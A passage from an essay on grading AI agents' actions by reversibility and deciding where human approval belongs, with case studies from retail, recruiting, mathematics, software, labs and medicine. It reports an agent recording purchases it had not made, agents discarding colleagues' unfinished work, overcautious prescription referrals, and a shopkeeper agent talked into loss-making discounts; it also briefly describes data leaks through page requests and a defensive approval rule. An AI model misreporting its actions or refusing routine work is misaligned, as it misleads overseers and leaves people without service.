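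Most of the disagreements were in the middle of the scale. The review confirmed 28 of 34 draft grades of R0 and 30 of 34 of R4, but only one of 31 grades of R1. It moved 15 of the other R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4, and moved 20 of the 33 R3 tools it covered to R4. So it was fairly easy to tell that a tool only reads or that it does something permanent, but much harder to tell whether someone could actually undo a change, which is the distinction that decides how much an agent may do without asking.

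The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which made the draft look worse than it would across the whole registry. When each class is weighted by its size, about 74% of the ratings match and about 31% of the tools fall in R4, compared with 21.5% in the draft. The 31% estimate is rough because three reclassified R0 tools account for more than half of the increase.

Waghmare and Sufi trace many of the differences between graders to unstated assumptions. Graders may assume different things about whether outsiders are watching a shared page, who can carry out the repair, or whether to count things that might go wrong. More effort won't settle these questions unless someone first writes down the conditions in which the agent will work.

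Even a simple action can have several grades. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in an ordinary text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from an editor that supports formatting. All three recovered the latest text if the web page had saved it as the user typed. In similar tests on files, code and databases, an undo sometimes erased a colleague's later work. A firm therefore has to test its undo procedure on its own systems before it relies on an R1 grade.

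A firm could try to base its grades on the labels that developers already attach to their tools. The Model Context Protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as one that deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their draft grade for 118 of them. The labels cannot show that an action is compensable. Following the labels would have let an agent use 20 tools without asking where the draft grade required approval, and would have required approval for 41 tools where the draft did not.

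A finer scale may not help either. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a recoverability score between 0 and 1, based on rules that a person writes for each kind of tool. An exact undo can score up to 1, a cancellation loses points for its fee, and anything irreversible scores 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least recoverable step. Kang and colleagues tested six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and blocked every action that scored below 0.8. Performance improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models did better on airline tasks, but one stronger model's average task score for the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Kang and colleagues stress that the recoverability score does not measure whether an action is safe or whether the user wanted it. A customer may want an irreversible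 action, such as a non-refundable purchase.

### Disclosure, and words that bind

A message to someone outside the organisation is easy to misgrade. Zhai and colleagues class an email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction can repair a wrong meeting time, but if the agent emails a patient's file to the wrong address, a correction can't make the recipient forget it. Waghmare and Sufi let a firm lower many grades for a good reason, such as a reliable backup, but never the grade of a disclosure.

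An agent can also disclose private data through tools that appear only to read. When it opens a web page, the address it requests can carry that data to whoever runs the site. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software requires approval for any later action in that session that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including 29 runs in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have paused the agent before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that requires approval before every change. It added only nine approval requests to 1,895 in the ordinary runs. All 11 extra cases depended on treating web pages as a possible leak, so the result is little evidence of how well the rule would work against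 other kinds of attack.

How easily a chatbot's mistakes can be undone depends on where it is used. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), which argues for letting agents decline to act, contrasts agents with chatbots, whose mistakes it describes as visible and recoverable because the user notices the error and corrects or ignores it, and nothing outside the conversation changes. Many people similarly assume that text is harmless until someone acts on it. This is often true when someone asks for help with an essay, but it is a poor assumption when a company's chatbot answers a customer.

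The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, shows why. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked one flight that day and another five days later. Air Canada then refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page explaining this.

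Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, without finding that the chatbot had made a contract. The airline had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answer was accurate, and the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on that answer and lost money. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

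The airline could change the chatbot's wording at any time, but that would not have helped Moffatt, who had already relied on the answer. Compensating him was cheap, but if a thousand customers had relied on the same answer, similar awards would have come to more than $800,000. A small-claims decision from one Canadian province does not settle the law elsewhere, but any chatbot that talks directly to customers can send them text before anyone at the firm has read it, even if producing text is all it can do. A draft-only agent avoids this by keeping its text inside the firm until a person has read it.

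### Grading a purchasing desk

The procedure can be applied to a whole job, such as that of a hypothetical purchasing desk that places 40 orders a week. A buyer spends 90 minutes handling each order by hand, or 60 hours a week in total. Of the 40 orders, 36 are for standard parts, and the desk can cancel them free of charge within a day. The other four are for parts that a supplier makes to the firm's own design, and are binding as soon as the desk places them.

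The firm is considering an agent that would prepare the orders and perhaps place them. One draft in ten would be wrong, or about four a week. If mistakes are equally common in both kinds of order, there would be one wrong draft for made-to-order parts every two and a half weeks. A buyer would need 15 minutes to check a draft and another 10 to repair a wrong one.

| What the agent might do | Grade | Reason |
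|---|---|---|
| Look up stock and past prices in the firm's records | R0 | It changes nothing |
| Save a draft order | R1 | The system keeps earlier versions, a buyer can restore them, and no supplier has seen the draft |
| Ask a supplier for a quote | R4 | The supplier learns what the firm wants to buy |
| Order standard parts | R2 for a day, then R3 or R4 | The desk can cancel freely for a day, and afterwards needs the supplier's consent |
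| Order made-to-order parts | R4 | The order is binding at once |
| Tell a supplier that an order is coming | R4 | The supplier may buy materials or turn away other work |

Cancelling an order for standard parts costs nothing, but the order is not R1, because the supplier has seen it and may have set the parts aside. A strict grader might even call it R4, since every order gives an outsider some information. Waghmare and Sufi's convention is to grade the change itself and ignore any message incidental to it, so the grade here depends on whether the desk can cancel the purchase.

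The quote request and the made-to-order purchase have the same grade, but their stakes differ greatly. It usually matters little if a supplier learns that the firm is interested in brackets, while a wrong order for made-to-order brackets leaves the firm with parts that nobody else wants. The desk therefore needs to estimate separately how much harm a mistake in each action would do. The four made-to-order purchases could easily cost more than the other 36 orders combined.

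The software may also fail to distinguish between the two kinds of order. Suppose the agent has three tools, for looking things up, saving drafts and placing orders. The ordering tool gets an R4 for the worst order it can place, so the reversibility ratio is two thirds whether the desk buys four made-to-order parts a week or forty. The firm can fix this by grading each order instead of the tool. Waghmare and Sufi advise that a rule which lowers a grade should name exactly what it allows. Here, the rule could give an R2 to orders for part numbers on an approved list of standard parts and leave all other orders at R4. A rule that searched for the words "made to order" would miss a bespoke part described in other words.

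The R2 grade also depends on the buyers' working hours. If the agent places an order on Friday afternoon and nobody looks at it until Monday, the free cancellation period will have passed, and the desk can return the wrong parts only if the supplier agrees.

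## Finding the irreversible steps in business and operations work

The purchasing desk needs to know when in the job an action comes, as well as its grade for whether it can be undone. A made-to-order purchase comes at the end, after the agent has compared prices and drafted the order, so a buyer can place the order and leave the rest to the agent. A request for a quote comes in the middle, and the agent can't finish the draft until the supplier answers. If a buyer has to send every request, the agent has to keep stopping to wait for the buyer.

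### A test for any job

Take a recent example of the finished work and list its irreversible actions. Cross out those where a mistake would hardly matter, such as meeting reminders. Then ask three questions about each action that remains:

1. Could the agent have finished its preparation before this action? If so, the irreversible step comes at the end, and a draft-only agent can do nearly everything else.
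2. Did the next piece of work depend on how the outside world responded? If so, irreversible steps are interleaved with the work, and a draft-only agent has to stop at each one until a person takes it.
3. Would the customer still want a version that the firm could withdraw? If not, the commitment is the product, and the firm can't make the step recoverable without selling something else.

An action can fit more than one description. For example, issuing an insurance policy is an irreversible step that comes at the end, after the insurer has prepared the policy, and the policy is worth buying only because the insurer can't withdraw it after a fire.

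It also helps to count how often the agent has to hand over to a person. If that person takes two hours to respond each time, a job with one irreversible step at the end waits two hours, while a job with twelve irreversible steps spread through it waits 24 hours.

### Jobs with one step at the end

A draft-only agent can do nearly all the preparation for a contract, as in the earlier example where a lawyer approved only the final version. It can't sign the contract, and it can't send a draft to the other side either, because the draft shows what the firm would accept. If the two sides exchange five drafts, a person has to release five documents as well as sign the last one. This still supports the reply that people can take the few final steps, since checking a draft usually takes much less time than writing it.

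When an article draws only on existing public records, the irreversible step is publication. An agent can write the article, check its figures and lay out the page, and an editor can decide whether to publish it. She can correct a web page within minutes, but if the article falsely accuses someone of fraud, many readers may never see the correction. Investigative reporting has an irreversible step much earlier, because once someone phones a company to ask about a leaked memo, the company knows about the leak. A draft-only agent can prepare the questions for that call but can't make it, so it is more useful for summarising court records than for investigating a company.

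Programmers already separate preparation from release. A draft-only agent can write a change, test it in an isolated copy of the software and prepare the new version, but it can't find out how the change works for real customers. If the new version has a bad layout, the team can reinstall the old one, but that won't recall emails the new version sent by mistake. Releasing to a few customers first limits the damage. The case for leaving releases to a person is strong if a team releases once a week, but weaker if it releases dozens of times a day.

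In hiring, the consequential steps are the offer and the rejection. A rejection can be hard to reverse, because the applicant may have taken another job by the time the firm calls her back. The firm also never sees how well she would have done, so a wrong rejection easily goes unnoticed. A draft-only agent can write the advertisement, summarise applications and suggest interview questions. Under a strict rule against irreversible actions, it can't conduct the interview, because nobody can take back what it tells an applicant.

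### An AI interviewer and a human decision

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested a less strict rule, under which an AI conducted job interviews and people decided whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Of the 70,884 applications the firm received between March and June 2025, 67,056 were eligible. They randomly assigned 40,103 of these applicants to an AI voice agent and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose.

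The AI used the same interview guide as the recruiters. It told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and a recruiter reviewed the interview and the scores before deciding whether to make an offer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, calls the experiment unusually direct evidence about outcomes.

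| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still had the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job after a month. In a survey of the firm's recruiters, 48% had predicted that the AI would lower retention and only 13% that it would raise it. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI.

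The offer rate was probably higher partly because the AI collected more information, covering a median of nine of the guide's 14 topics, compared with five for human interviewers. Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted and gave them higher scores, so more generous marking may explain some of the extra offers. Generous marking would normally bring in weaker staff, but among people who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by the AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of the others. The abstract of a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, reports that the new hires' productivity did not decline.

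The experiment supports the reply, because the firm got better results while people kept the most important decision. It also counts against the strictest version of the reply. The AI spoke to thousands of outsiders without anyone checking its words first, and some conversations went badly. The system failed in about 7% of the AI interviews, and the applicant refused to continue with an AI in another 5%. The firm could lose a good applicant this way, but a recruiter could still call most of these applicants back. A rule based on irreversibility alone would have banned the interviews, even though little was at stake in each one.

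The study had no group in which the AI made the decision, so the results can't show what the firm lost by keeping people in charge of offers. They do show that the work moved to the reviewers. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one. The findings come from one firm that fills similar jobs in large numbers, and one month is a short time in which to judge a hire. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at the firm.

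### Jobs where each step needs an answer

When a website fails, an engineer typically tries something, sees whether the errors stop, and uses the result to choose the next step. An agent that could only suggest commands would have to wait for a person after every attempt, a serious handicap during an outage. But many of these attempts are reversible. A draft-only agent can send visitors to a spare server and then send them back, or block a suspicious address and later unblock it. It can't wipe an infected computer, because that may destroy the evidence of how an intruder got in, and it can't announce a breach to customers.

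Incident response is therefore a better argument for letting agents act than for letting them act irreversibly. The decision is hard when the irreversible step is also urgent. For example, shutting down a shop's payment system during an attack loses sales that the shop may never get back, but waiting for approval could let the attacker take customers' card details.

In customer service, every reply goes to someone outside the firm, and the next reply depends on what the customer writes back. A draft-only agent can look up the order and draft each message, but an employee has to send it. If a conversation takes eight replies, she has to follow the whole exchange, which loses much of the time the agent was meant to save. Critics of draft-only agents are right that this work needs irreversible actions, though most of these actions are trivial. An agent that tells a customer where her parcel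 is can do little harm. A firm can let the agent send such messages and have an employee handle large refunds and statements about what a customer is entitled to, since *Moffatt v. Air Canada* showed that mistakes in such statements can be costly.

Sales and negotiation follow a similar pattern, but more is at stake in each message. Once a seller offers to accept $60, the buyer knows the seller will go that low, even if the seller withdraws the offer a minute later. A draft-only agent can research prices and suggest each offer, but a person has to send it and close the deal.

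In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold goods for 69 Anthropic employees without consulting them before closing a deal. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then got an agent with a $100 budget. Over a week, the agents posted listings, haggled and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then exchanged the goods. They generally thought the deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

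Approval would probably have prevented some mistakes. One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which he could have spotted at a glance. But people approving deals can more easily reject something they don't want than notice that they could have got a better price. In parallel markets where no goods changed hands, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, and in one case got $65 for a broken folding bike that the weaker one sold for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

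*Project Deal* shows that agents can close small deals by themselves, but it doesn't show that they need to. Anthropic could have let them negotiate the same way, then asked both owners to confirm each deal before the exchange. (Anthropic notes that it doesn't recommend leaving people out in real use.) With confirmation, though, a buyer's agent could agree to buy five bikes while its owner decided which one to keep, so sellers would have good reason not to rely on its word.

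### When the commitment is the product

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why it can be valuable to give up the freedom to change one's mind. He imagined a buyer who is willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay only $16,000. If the buyer merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller knows he will refuse it. If he could cancel the bet, the seller could wait for him to do so.

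Promises work the same way. Schelling pointed out that one of a company's legal privileges is the right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money, because lenders couldn't hold it to its promise to repay.

Firms sell this kind of commitment every day. A builder's fixed price protects the customer if timber becomes more expensive, and it would be worthless if the builder could raise it whenever timber did. Someone selling a used car wants a final payment before handing over the keys. If the buyer could take the money back for sixty days, the seller would want a higher price or would keep the car until then. The firm can offer an estimate instead of a fixed price, or a reversible payment instead of a final one, but the customer then gets something different and may pay less for it.

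No design can make these steps recoverable without changing what the customer gets, but a person can still take them. An agent can calculate the builder's fixed price and write the quote, and the customer gets the same promise if the builder signs it. The agent needs to be able to commit the firm only when the customer wants a binding answer faster than a person can give one, as when a driver buys insurance online at midnight.

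Limits on an agent's authority can help it negotiate. Schelling noted that a negotiator whose instructions can't easily be changed may bargain more effectively, because the other side knows he can't give way. An agent that can't sell for less than $60 without its owner's signature may hold out better than one that a persistent customer can talk down to $40.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers persuaded an agent to lower its prices. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, where it could promise them discounts or agree to special orders. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and stocked the shelves.

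The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from selling tungsten and other metal cubes, which customers had requested, for less than the agent paid for them. Customers persuaded the agent to hand out discount codes and give away goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers were getting the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end the codes, but it offered them again within days. It also failed to accept an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. An approval rule would not have prevented that mistake, because the agent took no action for anyone to approve.

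A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models and several new controls:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| The agent had to research costs and delivery times before it gave a quote | Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both became more realistic; Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes |
| The stock system always displayed what each item had cost | This made sales at a loss less likely |
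| The agent could ask for payment before it ordered an item | The shop ran less risk of buying goods that the customer then refused to pay for |
| A second AI acted as the agent's manager and had to approve its financial decisions | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |

The business largely eliminated loss-making weeks and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic made many of these changes together, and its employees grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. The AI manager probably contributed little, and Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money in spite of it. The manager used the same model as the shopkeeper and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused.

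Approval of purchases can't explain the improvement, because the agent needed a person to pay suppliers in both phases. By the time it asked someone to buy a cube, it might already have promised the cube to a customer at too low a price, and a person who saw only the purchase could easily approve it. The costly commitment was the earlier quote, which looked like ordinary conversation, so a check before the quote did more good. This supports the reply's general idea of checks before commitments, but it also shows how a firm can put its reviewer at the wrong step.

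The agent still made unwise promises in the second phase. An employee asked it to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The AI manager proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose to $0.80, the shop would pay the customer the difference, $60 in all, and if it fell to $0.50, the customer would pay the shop $60. This is the kind of commitment Schelling described. If either side could withdraw in January, whoever stood to lose would do so, and the agreement would be useless. Both AIs were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts on onions. The agent also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and dropped the idea when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

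Andon Labs has since given agents more authority. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop with a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna controls stock, prices and dealings with suppliers. Luna also interviewed and hired staff, but it made mistakes with their schedules and placed some large, unnecessary orders.

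People still made the longest commitments. The founders signed the lease before handing the shop over to the AI agent, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the staff are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

Lichtenberg also quotes Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, who doubts that people could now run the vending business much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and another of the company's agents was less impressive when about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested it by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

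These ventures show that an agent can take irreversible steps in a real business, but not that the business needs the agent to take them, because there was no comparison with a similar shop where a person approves the orders and quotes.

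## Finding the irreversible steps in research, medicine and physical work

In research that produces a text or a program, the irreversible step usually comes at the end, when someone publishes or installs it. Until then an agent can try thousands of proofs or versions and throw most of them away. In a laboratory each failed attempt uses up material, and in medicine it can harm a patient. A driverless car can't throw away a failed attempt, because it is already moving when it makes one.

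### Proofs that wait for a reader

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

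The model could write all of this without taking an irreversible action. OpenAI took that step when it published the manuscripts, though it left some room for repair by promising to issue corrections as new versions. On 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The mistake did little harm because few people can have built on the faulty proof in a day.

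A correct proof can have effects that are harder to repair. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in September that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted on Simon Willison's blog, 2026). He feared that researchers would stop sharing promising ideas. If a model solves the problem at the centre of a doctoral student's thesis, the student permanently loses the chance to solve it first.

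The manuscripts are also worth much less until someone has checked them. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, though this can't show that a result is new or important. If each family has one main result, about 215 results have no Lean version. One mathematician who spent two weeks checking each of these would need more than eight years. The outside panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The need for people to check the results therefore limits how fast mathematics can use this work, but letting the model publish by itself would only add to the number waiting to be checked.

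### A program that waits for its users

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. He wanted a language that prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in a good result.

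Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to the translation, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. Once every file was translated, the copies fixed some 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

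He could have abandoned the whole project at any point before he adopted it. In a comment that a Hacker News user called legerdemain reposted, Sumner wrote during the work that there was a very high chance he would throw all the code away. Each later stage exposed more people to a mistake:

| Stage | Date in 2026 | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes the new version on a separate branch | Until 14 May | Delete the branch |
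| Sumner merges it into Bun's main code | 14 May | Restore the old version from the project's history |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starts to use it | 17 June | Send users an update with the old version |
| Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust | 20 August | Users reinstall the previous version |

The repairs in the last two rows don't fix everything, since a user who lost an afternoon's work in a crash would not get it back. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his installed copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version, a month before *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable release. By early July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. In one, Claude had left a temporary number in place, which cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test had passed, but real projects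 reached that limit.

Agents could still destroy work inside the isolated copy. About two minutes after the main translation began, several instances of Claude were running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished work while others were working in the same folder. Sumner banned those commands. An isolated copy needs backups too, even if it is safe for everyone outside it.

The port is strong evidence that an agent can do a very large job before anyone takes an irreversible step, but it doesn't show that a person can check such a job by reading it. The change added more than a million lines, and Sumner relied on tests, Claude's reviews of its own work and his own reading of a large part of the code. A team without such thorough tests would have had much less reason to merge the change.

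The work also changed what counts as irreversible. Sumner notes that until recently a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language. It can now do so in 11 days for $165,000. Cheap agents may make some other one-way decisions affordable to reverse, at least where a firm owns everything it would need to rebuild.

### Research that needs judgement

Agents do worse when nobody can state in advance what would count as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on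 the model, further credit for experiments and open web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

The human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, though most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The problem was the agents' judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small datasets. They got AI reviews of their drafts, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but they responded by adding caveats and continuing in the same direction. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

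The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had answered the same questions in their own way. Two papers are also a small sample, although a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways in a run on one of the questions. Newer models may do better. The mathematics model was newer, so the kind of work only partly explains the contrast with its proofs.

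Neither agent failed because it had to wait for permission. A researcher who checked the work after the first day and told the agent its approach was a dead end might have helped far more than by approving the paper at the end. That is a reason to involve people in research, but it has little to do with whether anyone can undo the agent's actions.

### Experiments that use things up

Mixing chemicals in a test tube can't be undone, so a strict rule against irreversible actions would keep an agent out of laboratory work. The loss would be large, because a model can now direct thousands of experiments. In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory. They worked on making proteins in a liquid extracted from cells, without keeping any cells alive. GPT-5 chose the mixtures to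 try, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch.

Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the test protein fell 40% below the previous best. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals. Software checked that the robots could physically carry out each design before they started, which prevented some wasted batches. The result covers one protein and may not apply to others.

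Each mixture was irreversible, but nearly all were cheap, so the stakes depended mostly on the total. A scientist who took one minute to approve each mixture would have needed about 100 hours per round. She could instead approve a whole round at once, with a list of permitted ingredients and a spending limit, and stop the project after any round that went badly. The agent would then need only six approvals. The robots would still take thousands of irreversible steps after each approval, so this arrangement satisfies a draft-only rule only if the scientist counts as taking those steps when she approves the round.

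A list of ingredients matters because a cheap experiment can still be dangerous. A few cents' worth of chemicals can make a toxic gas, and a harmless-looking change to a microbe could make it spread more easily. A reviewer of such work needs to ask what the experiment might produce as well as what it consumes.

Trials on people differ from mixtures in a dish mainly because one step can do serious and permanent harm. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* (Suntharalingam et al., 2006) describes a London trial in which six healthy men received a new drug at intervals of about ten minutes. All six suffered multiple organ failure but survived. The doctors had given every dose before they could see how badly the first man would react. If they had waited a day after the first dose, they could have spared the other five. An agent could help design such a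 trial, and a safe design would require a wait between doses even if a person approved each one.

Releasing a living thing into the environment may be impossible to undo. If researchers release an engineered mosquito that breeds with wild ones, they can't collect its descendants. A small trial on an island limits the harm only if the insects stay there. An agent's work in preparing a release may be just as useful as its preparation in mathematics, but it makes sense for people to decide whether to go ahead, even if approval takes months, since the research before it has usually taken years.

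### Advising, deciding and treating

Medical software can advise a doctor who then decides on treatment, make the decision itself, or carry out the treatment. Only the treatment directly changes the patient's body, but a decision can lead to treatment without anyone reviewing the decision. Trials that compare AI advice with AI decisions can measure what the doctor adds.

Utah is testing the second arrangement. Its pilot, announced in January 2026, lets software from Doctronic renew prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's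 Hospital Review, reports that the pilot excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections. The software checks the patient's prescription history, asks medical questions and passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

State and federal law don't technically let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

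The pilot hands over authority in stages. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager, a doctor checks renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to a pharmacy. (Becker's Hospital Review instead gives this threshold as 250 prescriptions for each class of drug.) For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and a third phase follows. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor at every stage.

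In the first phase, a doctor can stop a wrong renewal before the patient gets the drug. In the second, the patient may already have taken some of it, so the review has to come soon enough to prevent serious harm. For many drugs, the next day is soon enough because the doctor can phone the patient and tell them to stop, whereas a review at the end of the month would catch the mistake after thirty doses.

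Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The software referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and TechTarget reports that doctors judged 31% of these referrals overcautious.

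Out of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed six or seven that a doctor would not have renewed as proposed, and it held up about nine that a doctor thought it could have renewed. The first kind of mistake isn't always harmful, since two doctors may disagree about a renewal. An agent's cautious refusal can also have effects that nobody can undo, because a patient who runs out of a drug for high blood pressure is at risk while she waits.

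These figures don't yet make a good case for removing the doctor. The doctors who reviewed the cases work with Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The sample is also too small to rule out rare but serious harm. If none of 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as about one in 400. Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot.

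The software may also lack information. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the health record kept by the patient's usual doctor. If a patient forgets to mention a recent blood test that shows kidney damage, even a more careful algorithm won't have that information.

Utah's case partly supports letting agents act. Many renewals are routine, and a doctor who must check each one is a bottleneck. But the first phase already delivers some of the benefit, because the software collects the answers and prepares the decision, and a doctor only confirms it. Nobody has yet measured how much more patients would gain without the doctor's check.

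Automated insulin pumps carry out treatment themselves. A sensor measures the wearer's glucose, and the pump adjusts the flow of insulin every few minutes, even during sleep, which is too often for a doctor to approve each adjustment. Nobody can take insulin back out of the body, but the wearer can often make up for a small excess by eating sugar. The device is useful because it gives small doses within limits set by a doctor, and those limits must prevent an overdose too large for the wearer to correct.

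### Actions that cannot wait

A car at 30 miles an hour would travel about 27 metres in the two seconds a remote operator might need to approve a turn of the wheel. Most steering movements are easy to correct, but only for a moment, so leaving the few irreversible steps to a person does not work for driving.

People can still make the decisions that allow more time. When a Waymo driverless car meets a blocked road, for example, it can request directions from a remote employee while it still controls the wheel and brakes. Regulators and the company also decide beforehand where the cars may drive. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020 and began charging for them throughout San Francisco in 2023, but took the public onto freeways only in late 2025. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

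The cars' safety record so far is good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) found that, compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or a death. The researchers work for Waymo, but American companies must report such crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check much of the count.

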